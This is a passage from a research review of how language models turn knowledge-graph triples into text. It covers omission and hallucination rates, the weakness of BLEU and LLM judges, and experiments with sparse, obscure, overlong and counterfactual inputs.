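T5-large left something out of 5.4% of the two-triple graphs, which makes $q$ about 2.7%. At that rate it would leave something out of 13% of five-triple graphs, but it did so in 34%. Each triple was therefore more likely to be omitted when the graph contained more triples. GPT-5 mini shows no such effect. Its 2.0% rate at two triples predicts 4.9% at five, and DeepSeek reported 5.3%. Granite also stayed close to its prediction. Nemotron's rate at five triples was about twice the prediction, 6.8% against 3.5%, but this is only about nine graphs.

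Fine-tuning can lead a diffusion language model to omit facts. Such a model starts from a row of blanks and fills them in any order, whereas T5 and most chatbots write from left to right. Wang, Devasier and Li (2026), in *What Gets Unmasked First?*, recorded the order in which the diffusion model LLaDA filled its blanks when writing up WebNLG graphs. Before fine-tuning, LLaDA had filled in 60.9% of the content words by the time it placed its first full stop, compared with 17.8% after fine-tuning. Placing the full stops and the end marker early fixes the length of the text, and Wang and colleagues say the model then drops facts if the space is too short or pads the text if it is too long. T5-large can't make this mistake because it reaches the full stop only after writing the sentence.

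The benchmarks provide little evidence about graphs with more than five triples. WebNLG graphs have at most seven, and only 45 of the 1,862 test graphs have six or seven. In that group, DeepSeek found failures in nine of GPT-5 mini's texts and one of Gemma 4's, while GLM found failures in four and one, respectively. Priyanka and colleagues expect errors to increase with larger graphs, but they did not test any. They also did not vary size on its own. Larger graphs may cover different subjects or have more complicated shapes, and either could make them harder to write up.

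### Why word-overlap scores mislead

People found missing triples in 11 of T5-large's 110 texts and in one of Nemotron's, although T5-large looks like the best of the six models on the scores that researchers most often report. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human-written references, was 58.6 on the 2017 WebNLG test set, compared with 55.5 for Nemotron and 51.9 for GPT-5 mini. T5-large also led on DART, with 47.9 against 41.8 to 45.0 for the others. A prompted model scored higher only on the 2020 WebNLG set, where Gemma 4 got 54.9 and T5-large 54.2.

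T5-large was trained on texts from the same collection as the references, so its wording tended to resemble theirs. A text that omits one fact in five loses only a few matching words, while a complete and accurate text that is worded differently can lose many. One WebNLG graph lists sweet potato as an ingredient of the dish binignit and sago as a main ingredient. GPT-5 mini's text kept that distinction, but the two reference texts shown in the paper mention both just as ingredients. GPT-5 mini therefore lost overlap partly because it followed the graph more closely than the human writers had.

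Lango and Dušek found a larger mismatch between BLEU scores and error rates. BART scored 0.435 on their version of BLEU and Llama 3.3 scored 0.362, but in the human check BART had added unsupported facts to 40% of its texts and Llama to 5%. BART lost its lead on test graphs from subject areas outside its training data, where it scored 0.305 and Llama scored 0.333.

Scores that don't use reference texts can fail in the same way. Priyanka and colleagues also tried GPTScore, which rates a text by the probability a language model assigns it, given the graph. A fluent text can score well on this measure with a fact missing. A text about the dish asam pedas scored −1.5, even though it left out the triple naming Malaysian Malays as an ethnic group of Malaysia. The complete and correct sentence "Above the Veil was produced in print" scored worse, at −5.5.

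Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of automatic scores in *Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation*. They compared 29 measures with human ratings of whether a text correctly represents its triples, using 100 texts from the 2017 WebNLG evaluation and 100 new ones about people and cities, written by five systems. Three people rated each text on a three-point scale. The measures compared each text with the triples themselves, so the results for BLEU don't apply exactly to its usual use, which is comparing a text with references.

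| Measure | Correlation with people, WebNLG texts | Correlation with people, new texts |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| BLEURT, a model trained to imitate human quality ratings | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Three LLM judges combined | 0.64 | 0.72 |

BLEU and similar overlap scores did poorly throughout. The highest correlation with human ratings in the study was 0.73, for BLEURT on the new texts after a change in how the triples were formatted. That accounts for only about half the variation in the ratings. Huidrom and colleagues note that correlations above 0.8 are common when both input and output are ordinary text. Because people gave one overall rating, the study can't show whether a measure is better at detecting omissions or additions.

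The formatting change also produced evidence of memorisation. Huidrom and colleagues replaced the vertical bars and underscores in the triples with spaces, leaving the facts unchanged. The combined LLM judges' correlation with people barely changed on the new texts (from 0.716 to 0.720) but fell from 0.635 to 0.367 on the WebNLG texts. The researchers attribute the drop to the judges having almost certainly seen the WebNLG data in training. They think the judges had been recognising which inputs and outputs belong together until the new format hid the match. If so, LLM judges' apparent skill on WebNLG comes partly from familiarity with the data. The three judges in this study are older than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, but Priyanka and colleagues say they can't rule out memorisation by their judges either.

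### What LLM judges miss

Priyanka and colleagues checked their two judges, DeepSeek and GLM, against the human labels. DeepSeek caught all 10 failures in T5-large's texts that involved a wrong relation or an altered name or value, and GLM caught 8. Of T5-large's 11 texts with omissions, DeepSeek found 10 and GLM found 9, and both identified the same missing triples as the human annotator. People found unsupported elaborations in 12 of the two models' texts, but the judges flagged only one of these.

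The judges' figures for prompted models are hard to interpret. DeepSeek reported failures in 8.5% of Nemotron's texts on the full test set, and people found them in 8.2% of the sample. These rates are close only by coincidence, because DeepSeek flagged six of Nemotron's texts within the sample and people considered only one of those six faulty. GLM flagged two, both wrongly. The judges also agreed with each other less on the prompted models (0.32 to 0.45) than on the fine-tuned ones (0.62 and 0.68), and judges disagree in experiments with invented facts too.

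The check may still overstate the judges' accuracy. The second researcher, who made the final decisions, could see the judges' explanations and may have been swayed by them. The count also omits any error that both the first annotator and the judges missed.

Language models used as judges can also report too many omissions. Lango and Dušek used Llama 3.3 as a judge on the full WebNLG test set, and it reported omissions in 53% of BART's texts, while their specialists had found them in 25% of the sample. Llama reported omissions in 8% of its own texts, close to the specialists' 6%.

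On the full test set, the judges of Priyanka and colleagues did catch some elaborations of one type, in which the model had reworded a relation so that it meant more than the graph says:

| Relation in the graph | Wording in the text |
|---|---|
| club | "plays for" |
| largest city | "county seat" |
| language | "official language" |

Some of these examples are more serious than others. A county seat is where the county's government sits, which may not be the largest city. A widely spoken language may have no official status. "Plays for" is how most people would describe a footballer's link to a club, and the prompt told the models to use the most natural wording for relations. But it would be wrong for a coach, and it implies that the player is still at the club. "County seat" counts as a fusion error, though an unusual one, because the model strengthened a single fact instead of joining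 two.

None of these studies counts fusion errors separately, so nobody knows how many of Nemotron's nine elaborations were fusions. Priyanka and colleagues gave their judges an added detail as the example of an unsupported fact. In that example, the text says a novel was published in English, but the graph doesn't mention the language. They gave no example of a false connection between two facts both in the graph.

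Other evidence also suggests that LLM judges find additions harder to detect than omissions. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues took matching pairs of graphs and texts from WebNLG, introduced errors, and asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to list the errors as triples. They scored the lists by F1, which is high only if a judge finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. GPT-5.1 scored 82 out of 100 on omitted facts, 78 on incorrect facts and 18 on added facts.

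The score of 18 on extra facts probably exaggerates the judge's weakness. To get credit for an omission, the judge can copy the triple from the input. For an extra fact, it has to build the triple from the text and match the answer key's names and relation exactly. A judge that detected the addition but called the relation "spouse" instead of "husband" would get no credit. Smaller models trained on the same kind of error scored up to 82 on extra facts, but they may also have learned from that training how the key names its relations.

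On restaurant descriptions in which people had marked the errors, three open-weight judges flagged 80% to 93% of the texts with additions, but they also flagged so many other texts that at most 5% of their flags were correct. The human labels are also doubtful here, because the annotators agreed so little on what counts as added.

Efimov-Zhang and colleagues made their artificial errors by removing, adding or altering triples, or by joining two texts. None of these methods inserts a "because" or an "after which" between two facts, so a model trained on these errors gets no direct training examples of that kind of fusion.

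### The 2024 studies and what has changed

Two years earlier, prompted models made far more errors. For *Beyond Reference-Based Metrics*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) collected records between November 2023 and January 2024 to get data that no model could have seen. The records covered weather, phones, ice hockey, health statistics and Wikidata entities. Kasner and Dušek tested three open models with 7 billion parameters each (Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The prompt included no worked examples and told the models not to add any information. Paid annotators found at least one error in about 80% of the open models' texts.

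The Wikidata part of the study is the closest to the task considered here. Each model described 100 entities from lists of their properties.

| Texts about Wikidata entities with | Llama 2 | Mistral | Zephyr | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 87% | 67% | 66% | 38% |
| A statement that the data can't confirm | 79% | 44% | 49% | 27% |
| A statement that contradicts the data | 12% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

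Even then, additions far outnumbered contradictions. When asked to describe the company Driven Brands, Mistral and GPT-3.5 each wrote one sentence calling it an American automotive services business. Llama 2 added a founding year, a headquarters in Charlotte and the names of four of the company's brands. The annotators did not count omissions, so a model that wrote very little had an advantage.

The annotators were members of the public, and when two of them marked the same texts, they agreed only moderately on the number of errors in each text. Kasner and Dušek also used GPT-4 as a judge and, as with Nemotron, the totals were similar but the verdicts differed. Across all five kinds of data, GPT-4 and the annotators each marked about 21% of the words as wrong, but they agreed on less than 6%.

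In *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models*, Mahapatra and Garain (2024) fine-tuned twelve models from five families on five datasets, including WebNLG and DART, and had three students check a sample of texts from six of the models. On DART, the students found incorrect or irrelevant facts in 32% of the texts by T5-base, 22% by T5-large, and 15% and 17% by the two sizes of Llama 2. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones in the same family, but the larger Llama 2 did not.

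With only 20 texts per model and dataset, a difference of a few percentage points isn't meaningful. Majority votes on 20 texts can only give multiples of 5%, so it isn't clear where the figures of 32% and 17% come from.

Mahapatra and Garain also report that models become less consistent when the human-written reference text departs from the source data. In one of their examples, a restaurant description calls the place reasonably priced when the data gives no price. A model trained on such texts may well learn to add facts. But the drop in consistency was measured with automatic scores at test time, and the researchers explain that these scores normally compare the model's text with the reference. A model that sticks to the data will lose points if the reference contains extra facts, so the drop may be due as much to the scoring as to the models.

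Since then, prompted models have caught up with fine-tuned ones on overlap scores and now omit fewer facts. In an earlier study that Priyanka and colleagues cite, GPT-3 scored 20 BLEU on the 2017 WebNLG set without examples. The four prompted models of 2026 scored between 52 and 56 with three examples. People found unsupported content in 8% of Nemotron's WebNLG texts. In earlier evaluations, they found statements they couldn't confirm from the data in 27% of GPT-3.5's Wikidata texts and 79% of Llama 2's. The type of error has changed less. Contradictions were already the smaller problem in 2024, and none of Nemotron's nine failures was a contradiction.

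It is unclear how much of this improvement is real, because Kasner and Dušek used new data and no examples, while the 2026 models were given three similar examples and a test set that has been public for years. A model that has memorized a WebNLG reference text will include the right facts without working from the triples. Repeating the 2024 test with today's models on newly collected Wikidata entries would answer the question, but none of these studies did that.

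None of these counts include the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-5 mini is a small model from an earlier generation. Priyanka and colleagues also tried the full GPT-5, but they found little improvement and reported only the cheaper model. They based that choice on overlap and similarity scores, which are a poor guide to faithfulness, so the full model may add or omit facts at quite a different rate.

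## Experiments with few facts and little-known subjects

Benchmark counts show how often models make errors, but not whether they invent facts because they have too little material. Input can be sparse in three ways. A small input contains only one or two triples. The graph records little about a little-known subject, however many triples the prompt contains. An overlong request is for more text than the facts can fill, such as 300 words about Ana Ruiz from four triples.

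Few facts and little-known subjects often occur together, but they don't have to. A prompt can contain one triple about London or seven about an obscure cartoonist, and either is enough if the user wants only a sentence.

| Situation | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Small input | The model adds facts from memory, or details typical of such subjects | Delete triples, keeping the subject and requested length fixed |
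| Little-known subject | The model remembers little, so it guesses what is typical | Compare famous and obscure subjects with the same relations, number of triples and requested length |
| Overlong request | The model fills the spare space with additions | Change only the requested length |

The prediction for little-known subjects is the least certain, because obscurity could raise or lower the number of facts a model adds. A model has memorized a lot about London, so it has plenty to add, most of which will be true. It has memorized little or nothing about an obscure cartoonist, so it may add less or guess. Additions about obscure subjects should be false more often.

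### Removing facts

The WebNLG results are some evidence against the first prediction, because faithfulness failures were rarest on the smallest graphs. But the LLM judges used to detect these failures missed most elaborations, and the prompt set no minimum length. The graphs also differed in more than size, so a better test would delete triples from one graph and compare what the model writes each time.

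Direct tests of this kind are scarce. Chisholm, Radford and Hachey (2017), in *Learning to generate one-sentence biographies from Wikidata*, trained neural networks to write the opening sentence of a person's Wikipedia article from Wikidata facts. They excluded people with fewer than six recorded facts, whose records would have been most useful here, because those records didn't contain enough to reconstruct a summary. Of the people who remained, 95% had between six and eight facts.

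Their examples still show how a model fills in a missing fact. Wikidata described Joseph "Flip" Nuñez as a jazz musician but gave no instrument. One network wrote that he was a trumpeter and another that he was a drummer, both plausible guesses. According to Wikipedia, he was a pianist.

The networks may have learned from their training texts to add facts that were not in their input. Chisholm and colleagues checked sentences about 50 people by hand and found that only 81% of the facts in Wikipedia's own sentences matched the Wikidata input, compared with 93% for the one of the two networks that readers preferred. Wikipedia's writers regularly included facts missing from the record, so training on their sentences could have taught the network to do the same, whether the record was full or not.

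Training also seems to matter. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to count errors in texts that three sizes of the Qwen3 model wrote about Wikidata entities. With prompting alone, the models averaged 0.20 to 0.28 uncheckable statements per text. After fine-tuning on WebNLG, whose texts stay fairly close to their triples, they averaged 0.03 to 0.08. But misleading statements rose from 0.04–0.08 per text to 0.14–0.20. Only the training differed, so the number of facts in the input can't explain these changes.

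*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares inputs of different lengths in a related task. Six models wrote overviews of restaurants and nightlife venues from Yelp records and up to three customer reviews, and annotators marked every passage that contradicted the input or went beyond it. Texts averaged 1.51 such passages for the shortest third of the inputs, 1.48 for the middle third and 1.49 for the longest. This is weak evidence about the effect of the number of facts, because a long review can make an input longer without adding much information about the business.

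Niu and colleagues also noticed that some models treated an empty field in a record as a "no". For example, an empty field for outdoor seating could become a statement that the restaurant had none. A knowledge graph usually has no triple for an unknown fact, so the prompt contains no empty field to misread. The error could still occur if a system fills a fixed form from the graph before prompting the model.

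Researchers who study question answering do delete facts deliberately, but often because they want the model to fill the gap. *Generate-on-Graph* (2024) randomly removed triples from the path between a question and its answer. If the triple giving Cupertino's time zone was missing, the model was supposed to recall it or infer it from the rest of the graph. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) uses the same deletion method at two levels, but comes closer to testing faithfulness because it measures how many of the links a system restores have no supporting passage.

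Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, deleted a triple only if other triples led to the same answer. For example, they deleted the fact that one man was another's brother, but kept the facts that the first was a child's uncle and the second was that child's father. Six retrieval systems found the affected answers much less often after the deletions, even though the indirect evidence was still in the graph.

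Most of the tests replaced the entities' names with random numbers so that the models couldn't rely on what they remembered. Scores rose considerably when the researchers restored the names, and they took this as a sign that the models were using parametric memory. That is a reasonable explanation, but names also help a model tell what kind of thing an entity is, for example that "New York" is a place and "Ian Holm" is a person, which it can't tell from random numbers.

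The expected answers also show that this task is far from faithful verbalisation. In one example, the system is supposed to infer that a child's uncle is the father's brother, though he may be the mother's. In another, it is supposed to infer that the budget of the film *Annie Hall* was in US dollars because the film is from the United States, which contains New York, whose economic output the graph gives in dollars. Zhou and colleagues accepted rules that held in as few as 30% of the cases where they applied. Under the strict definition of $C(G)$, a text that stated either conclusion as fact would contain a fusion error, yet it would count as a success on this benchmark.

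The effect also depends on which fact is missing. *MissDiag* (2026) found that removing evidence close to the answer hurt performance most consistently, while removing context near the source could make no difference or even help. The paper warns that a lower score can reflect the missing evidence, the system's response to it, or how the test is marked. None of these question-answering studies shows what a model adds when it has to write a description from the remaining facts.

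### Famous and obscure subjects

*TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026) compared texts about well-known and little-known Wikidata entities, classified mainly by their number of claims, or recorded facts. A few entities have very many claims and most have few. In each category, such as artists or airports, the researchers took 20,000 entities and set the dividing line at the minimum number of claims needed to be in the top 20%, which accounts for 80% of all claims. Entities above the line are "head" entities, such as London and Google, and those below it are "long-tail" entities, such as the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel. The researchers then narrowed the long-tail group to entities with a Wikipedia page in only one of the study's three languages.

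The benchmark has 615 sets of triples, each in English, Spanish and Italian, for a total of 1,845 data units. Volunteers wrote some of the reference texts, and most of the others came from machine translation with automatic correction. Six small models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, wrote texts without seeing any examples. Their instructions were to use only the input triples.

Draetta and colleagues measured the results mainly in two ways. BERTScore estimates how close a text is in meaning to a reference text, using numerical vectors for the words. Perplexity measures how unexpected a model finds a text. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_N$, it is

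$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

If the model gave every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. The table shows the averages across the three languages.

| Model | BERTScore, long-tail | BERTScore, head | Perplexity, long-tail | Perplexity, head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.49 | 0.50 | 102 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 135 | 74 |
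| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.50 | 0.51 | 183 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.58 | 139 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.53 | 0.56 | 4,725 | 3,488 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.62 | 0.64 | 456 | 797 |

Similarity was slightly lower for long-tail entities with all six models, and perplexity was higher with five. Draetta and colleagues conclude that the models are biased against rare entities. But scores based on shared words or letters were sometimes higher for long-tail entities. In Italian, Gemma 12B scored 60.7 out of 100 on one such measure for long-tail entities and 57.0 for head entities.

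These scores don't show that the models fabricated more about obscure subjects. BERTScore, like BLEU, can fall when a text omits something or words it differently from the reference, as well as when it adds something. The long-tail and head entities also come with different facts, so some of the gap between them may come from relations that are harder to express. Scores also vary with the source of the reference text. Qwen 7B averaged 0.60 against machine-translated references and 0.53 against human-written ones, a bigger difference than the one between long-tail and head entities.

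Perplexity is no better as evidence of fabrication, because an unusual name can raise it even in a faithful sentence. When the researchers measured the perplexity of entity names alone in a preliminary check, long-tail names generally scored higher. A false but commonplace addition may be very predictable and therefore have low perplexity. If higher perplexity did mean more fabrication, Gemma 12B would be fabricating less about obscure entities than about famous ones.

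The paper gives examples of unsupported additions and omissions but doesn't count them. The most striking example concerns a famous subject, Karl Marx. Given triples stating that he was stateless and that his wife was Jenny von Westphalen, a model wrote in Italian that he was apathetic towards citizenship and preferred to be stateless. The word for apathetic, "apatico", may have been a slip for "apolide", meaning stateless, but that wouldn't explain the preference, which isn't in the input. Draetta and colleagues suspect that models add more content when they write about head entities, which would help explain why overlap scores were sometimes lower for those entities.

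*Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs* (2023), an earlier study of ChatGPT, fits this suspicion. It compared texts about real and fictional data and found that the most common error was text incompatible with the triples for real data, and missing information for fictional data. A fictional subject is an extreme case of a little-known one, since the model can't remember anything about it. The result suggests that familiarity can cause errors too, but it doesn't show how often models add details about real but obscure people.

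### Asking for more text

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest test of how requested length affects accuracy. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, changing only the requested word count. A second system split each biography into separate facts and checked them against Wikipedia and, if necessary, Google. At 100 words, 94.5% of the facts were correct, compared with 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at about 500. For 140 subjects other than people, accuracy fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

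If the number of facts grows in proportion to word count, the 500-word biographies contain eight to nine times as many false statements as the 100-word ones. The exact trend is somewhat uncertain because the checker disagreed with human annotators on about 11% of facts, which is more than the four-point fall in accuracy. The comparison therefore depends on the checker being about equally reliable at every length.

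Zhao and colleagues then tested three explanations. One was that early mistakes lead to later ones. They made the opening sentence of each biography less accurate, for example by giving Harrison Ford the wrong date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue. The rest of the text was 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% after the original opening.

The researchers also tested another explanation, that the model loses track as its own text grows longer. They asked for a section of 100 to 500 words on a person's early life, followed by a 200-word section on the person's career. The career section was about 92% accurate however long the first section was.

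The remaining explanation, which Zhao and colleagues call facts exhaustion, was that the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then turns to less certain details. They compared 400-word texts on one part of a person's life with 400-word texts divided equally between two parts. For early life and career, accuracy was 86.0% when each text covered one topic and 88.3% when it covered both. The other pairs of topics showed similar gains. Accuracy therefore seems to fall because the model is asked for more words on the same topic, rather than because the whole answer is longer.

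These biographies came entirely from parametric memory, because the prompt supplied no facts. With a knowledge graph, the supplied facts could run out after a sentence or two, which might make the effect much stronger. But the prompt also lists exactly which facts are available, and it can tell the model to stop when it has used them. Testing this would require giving a model the same triples with requests for, say, 40, 150 and 300 words, and counting the unsupported additions, which none of the studies described here did. Verbalisation prompts often remove the pressure to write more. The one in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) asks for one sentence, or two short ones if needed, and forbids the model to "infer, assume, embellish, or generalize" beyond the triples.

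Studies that only compare long and short answers can't replace that experiment. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that incorrect answers tended to be longer than correct ones, but harder questions may produce both longer answers and more mistakes. Niu and colleagues found more unsupported or contradictory passages in longer responses, but they counted such passages per response, and a longer response has more room for them.

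The position of the errors in the restaurant texts also fits poorly with the idea that models start inventing when the supplied facts run out. If they did, errors should cluster near the end, as they did in the question-answering and summarisation tasks. In the restaurant task, a larger share occurred in the first half, where the models were describing attributes of the business. Many of those errors involved misreading the record rather than running out of things to say.

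Asking for a particular length doesn't always increase errors. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that a prompt specifying an answer's length and structure reduced the measured hallucination rate from 83.6% to 12.3% in one instruction-tuned model and from 72.8% to 14.8% in another. A base model, which had no such training and largely ignored the request, improved only from 92.9% to 90.4%. The new prompt changed more than the length, so this result doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues', but it shows that a test of length has to keep the rest of the prompt the same.

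*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports an experiment with image descriptions that could be adapted to knowledge graphs. The researchers gave models different amounts of information about a picture and asked them to describe other details. They kept every prompt at four sentences, adding filler when they gave less information, to separate the effect of what had already been said from the effect of prompt length. A knowledge-graph version could give the model a text that already covers some of the triples and ask it to continue.

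### Answering or abstaining

A model with too few facts can also decline to answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this choice in retrieval systems. They call a context sufficient for a question if it supports some plausible answer. That answer doesn't have to be true, and applying the definition doesn't require knowing the right one. A context that says only that Bob's mother was born in New York is insufficient for a question about where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it also says that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

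These experiments used ordinary text as context, such as passages from Wikipedia, rather than triples. Gemini 1.5 Pro classified each context as sufficient or insufficient, and its labels matched human labels in 93% of 115 difficult test cases. For one set of questions that required combining several facts, it classified 55.4% of the contexts as insufficient.

Models were less likely to decline to answer when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, since retrieval often supplies the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the context was insufficient, and Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context may make a model more confident.

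The models also answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases with insufficient context. Some of these answers were learned in training, some combined a retrieved fact with a learned one, and some were correct guesses on yes-or-no questions. A user who wants the right answer may welcome this, but an answer that depends on a fact learned in training isn't faithful to the context.

Joren and colleagues sorted existing questions by whether the context was sufficient, rather than removing the decisive fact from the same context, so the questions with insufficient context may also have been harder. A model asked a question can answer or abstain, whereas a model verbalising one triple about Ana Ruiz can write one correct sentence and stop. In verbalisation, a tendency to answer too readily might appear as an unnecessary second sentence.

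### Too few facts and too many

The idea that models add facts when they have too few and the benchmark finding that omissions rise as graphs grow could both be true if what matters is the number of facts relative to the length of the text. Suppose a text needs about eight words for each triple. Four triples would take about 32 words, far short of a 300-word request. Forty triples would need about 320 words, so a 100-word limit would force the model to omit or compress many of them.

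This can't be the whole explanation for the WebNLG results. Those prompts set no tight limit, yet omissions still increased, and faithfulness failures rose too instead of falling. One possible reason is that larger graphs contain more pairs of facts that a model could connect wrongly. Two triples form one pair and seven form 21, since $n$ triples form $n(n-1)/2$. Fusion errors could therefore increase with the number of triples, while additions from memory increase with the space the supplied facts leave unfilled.

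An experiment could separate these effects by asking models for texts of several lengths from two, four or eight triples about famous and obscure subjects. Annotators would need to record omissions, false links between supplied facts, and details from outside the input as separate errors. If outside details appear mainly because the requested text is too long for the supplied facts, a short text from two triples should contain few of them, even when the subject is obscure.

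## Experiments with false and invented facts

A model that receives the triple (Barack Obama, birthYear, 1961) and writes that Obama was born in 1961 may have taken the year from the triple or from what it learned in training. Researchers can tell the two apart by giving the model false or invented triples. A counterfactual triple swaps an entity for another of the same type, as in (Lady Gaga, birthYear, 1961). A fictional triple uses made-up names and values, as in (Wonyer Lator, birthYear, 4397). A faithful text repeats whatever the triple contains. If the model writes that Lady Gaga was born in 1986, the year almost certainly came from training.

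A model has no memorized facts to help it with a fictional input, while a counterfactual input contradicts facts it has memorized. If this contradiction causes the errors, models should do worse on counterfactual inputs than on fictional ones. If they do about equally badly on both, unfamiliar names or the general strangeness of the data are more likely causes.

Swapping entities at random produces strange data. Axelsson and Skantze introduced this design in their 2023 study of ChatGPT, *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*. They sorted the swapped dates so that fewer people would have a death date before their birth date, but one graph still had someone born in 1975 competing in a sporting event in 1970.

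### From ChatGPT to a shared task

Axelsson and Skantze took 70 graphs about people from Wikidata, each with seven triples, and made a counterfactual and a fictional copy of each. ChatGPT wrote a sentence for the first triple and then worked the other six into the text. Crowd workers checked the results, but their agreement was barely above chance, so the researchers labelled all 1,470 triples themselves.

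| Input | Triples stated | Triples missing | Triples contradicted | Texts with added information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 471 | 2 | 17 | 12 of 70 |
| Counterfactual | 470 | 8 | 12 | 10 of 70 |
| Fictional | 468 | 13 | 9 | 9 of 70 |

Contradictions were most common with true data. If ChatGPT had been correcting false facts, they should have been most common with counterfactual data. The mix of errors differed significantly between factual and fictional inputs. However, the test treated the triples as independent, even though each group of seven came from the same text, so a few texts with many errors could account for much of the difference.

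The rate of added information hardly varied. With all three kinds of input, ChatGPT repeatedly added that the subject was "survived by" a spouse, child or parent. When the relative is in the input, this is a fusion error, because it turns a family tie and a death into a claim about who died first. ChatGPT can't have remembered who outlived an invented person. It had presumably learned that texts about dead people tend to mention surviving relatives, so a model can add a false link from this pattern without remembering anything about the subject.

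In 2024, GEM, a research initiative that organises shared tasks in text generation, tested more systems with the same design. According to GEM's *Shared Task* (2024), the inputs came from WebNLG and from 1,800 new Wikidata graphs whose relations do not occur in WebNLG. Each graph had a factual, a counterfactual and a fictional version. Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, who organised the task, reported the human ratings in the Association for Computational Linguistics' *Proceedings of the 18th International Natural Language Generation Conference* (2025). At least two crowd workers rated each text from 1 to 7 on whether it contained all the information in the triples and whether it contained only that information.

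Six English systems covered both sources. Five used a language model for at least part of the writing, and the sixth, RDFpyrealb, used only hand-written rules. The table shows the average ratings for those five, and a higher score means fewer errors.

| Input | Omissions, five systems | Omissions, rules only | Additions, five systems | Additions, rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 5.35 | 5.60 | 5.35 | 5.27 |
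| Counterfactual | 5.15 | 5.57 | 4.90 | 5.19 |
| Fictional | 5.17 | 5.54 | 5.01 | 5.25 |

RDFpyrealb serves as a control because it has no world knowledge. If the raters had marked sentences down just for looking false, its scores should have dropped too, but they barely changed. The language models' scores dropped, more for additions than for omissions. Most of that drop also occurred with fictional data, so contradiction with real-world facts can explain only a small part of the average drop.

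Systems differed in which kind of data lowered their scores most, which the average does not show. The system built on Mixtral, the largest model among the five, scored 5.88 for additions on factual data, 5.33 on counterfactual data and 5.76 on fictional data. A GPT-4 system that entered only the WebNLG half had a similar pattern (5.82, 5.29 and 5.73). Both lost points mainly when the data contradicted what the model might know. A system using the smaller Llama 2 did worst on fictional data (4.91, 4.49 and 4.28), which looks more like trouble with unfamiliar names. In Spanish, all three systems also scored lower for additions on counterfactual than on factual data, but none was purely rule-based, so none can serve as a control.

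Bad style may also have affected the raters' judgement of accuracy. Sedoc and colleagues found that people's scores for accuracy and fluency rose and fell together. The grammar scores of all five language-model systems fell on counterfactual data, while RDFpyrealb's rose slightly. Some of the apparent increase in additions could therefore be the raters' reaction to clumsier sentences. Four LLM judges with the same instructions gave much higher scores than the human raters, and their average score for additions dropped less, from 6.64 to 6.49. But LLM judges often miss additions, so their scores don't establish whether style affected the human raters.

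### Local facts from Czechia and Slovakia

The largest experiment of this kind appears in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, which Kochelka, Dušek and two colleagues at Charles University in Prague published in September 2026. They started from questions that native speakers had written about local topics in Czech and Slovak Wikipedia. A language model converted the questions and answers into triples, and the researchers then replaced entities with real or invented ones of the same type. This produced 2,847 inputs of one to nine triples, of which 1,023 were factual, 912 counterfactual and 912 fictional.

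Nine open-weight models, with 1.7 billion to 122 billion parameters, wrote up every input in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers in Germany. They produced 102,492 texts, too many to check by hand, so an LLM judge, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, rated each text for faithfulness from 1 to 5.

False data lowered scores very little, although Kochelka and colleagues had expected it to cause trouble. On the 912 inputs that existed in all three versions, the average score was 4.49 for factual data, 4.46 for fictional data and 4.44 for counterfactual data. The exact gap between factual and counterfactual data was 0.049 points. That is about the gap you would get if one text in 20 lost a single point, or if one in 80 fell from 5 to 1.

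Input length and output language affected scores more. Texts written from four or more triples scored 0.17 points lower than those written from single triples, and texts in Upper Sorbian scored 1.41 points lower than texts in English, mostly because small models couldn't write the language. The two largest models scored near the top of the scale on all three kinds of input, averaging 4.94 on factual inputs and 4.92 on each of the other two.

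The use of local facts weakens this as a test of conflict between the input and what the models already learned. Models are less likely to have seen local facts in training, but a false fact can't contradict something a model never learned. When asked to label each input as factual, counterfactual or fictional, the best model was right 54% of the time, and the three small ones did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. The models may not have recognized many of the counterfactual inputs as false.

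Kochelka and colleagues also grouped the texts by the label the writing model had given the input. If disbelief caused errors, a model should do worse on inputs it had labelled counterfactual. The large models scored 4.94 on inputs they labelled factual and 4.92 on those they labelled counterfactual. The medium-sized models scored higher on inputs they labelled counterfactual (4.80 against 4.72). The small models scored much lower on them as a group (3.44 against 3.88), but two of the three individually scored higher, so the group difference mostly reflects how often each model chose each label.

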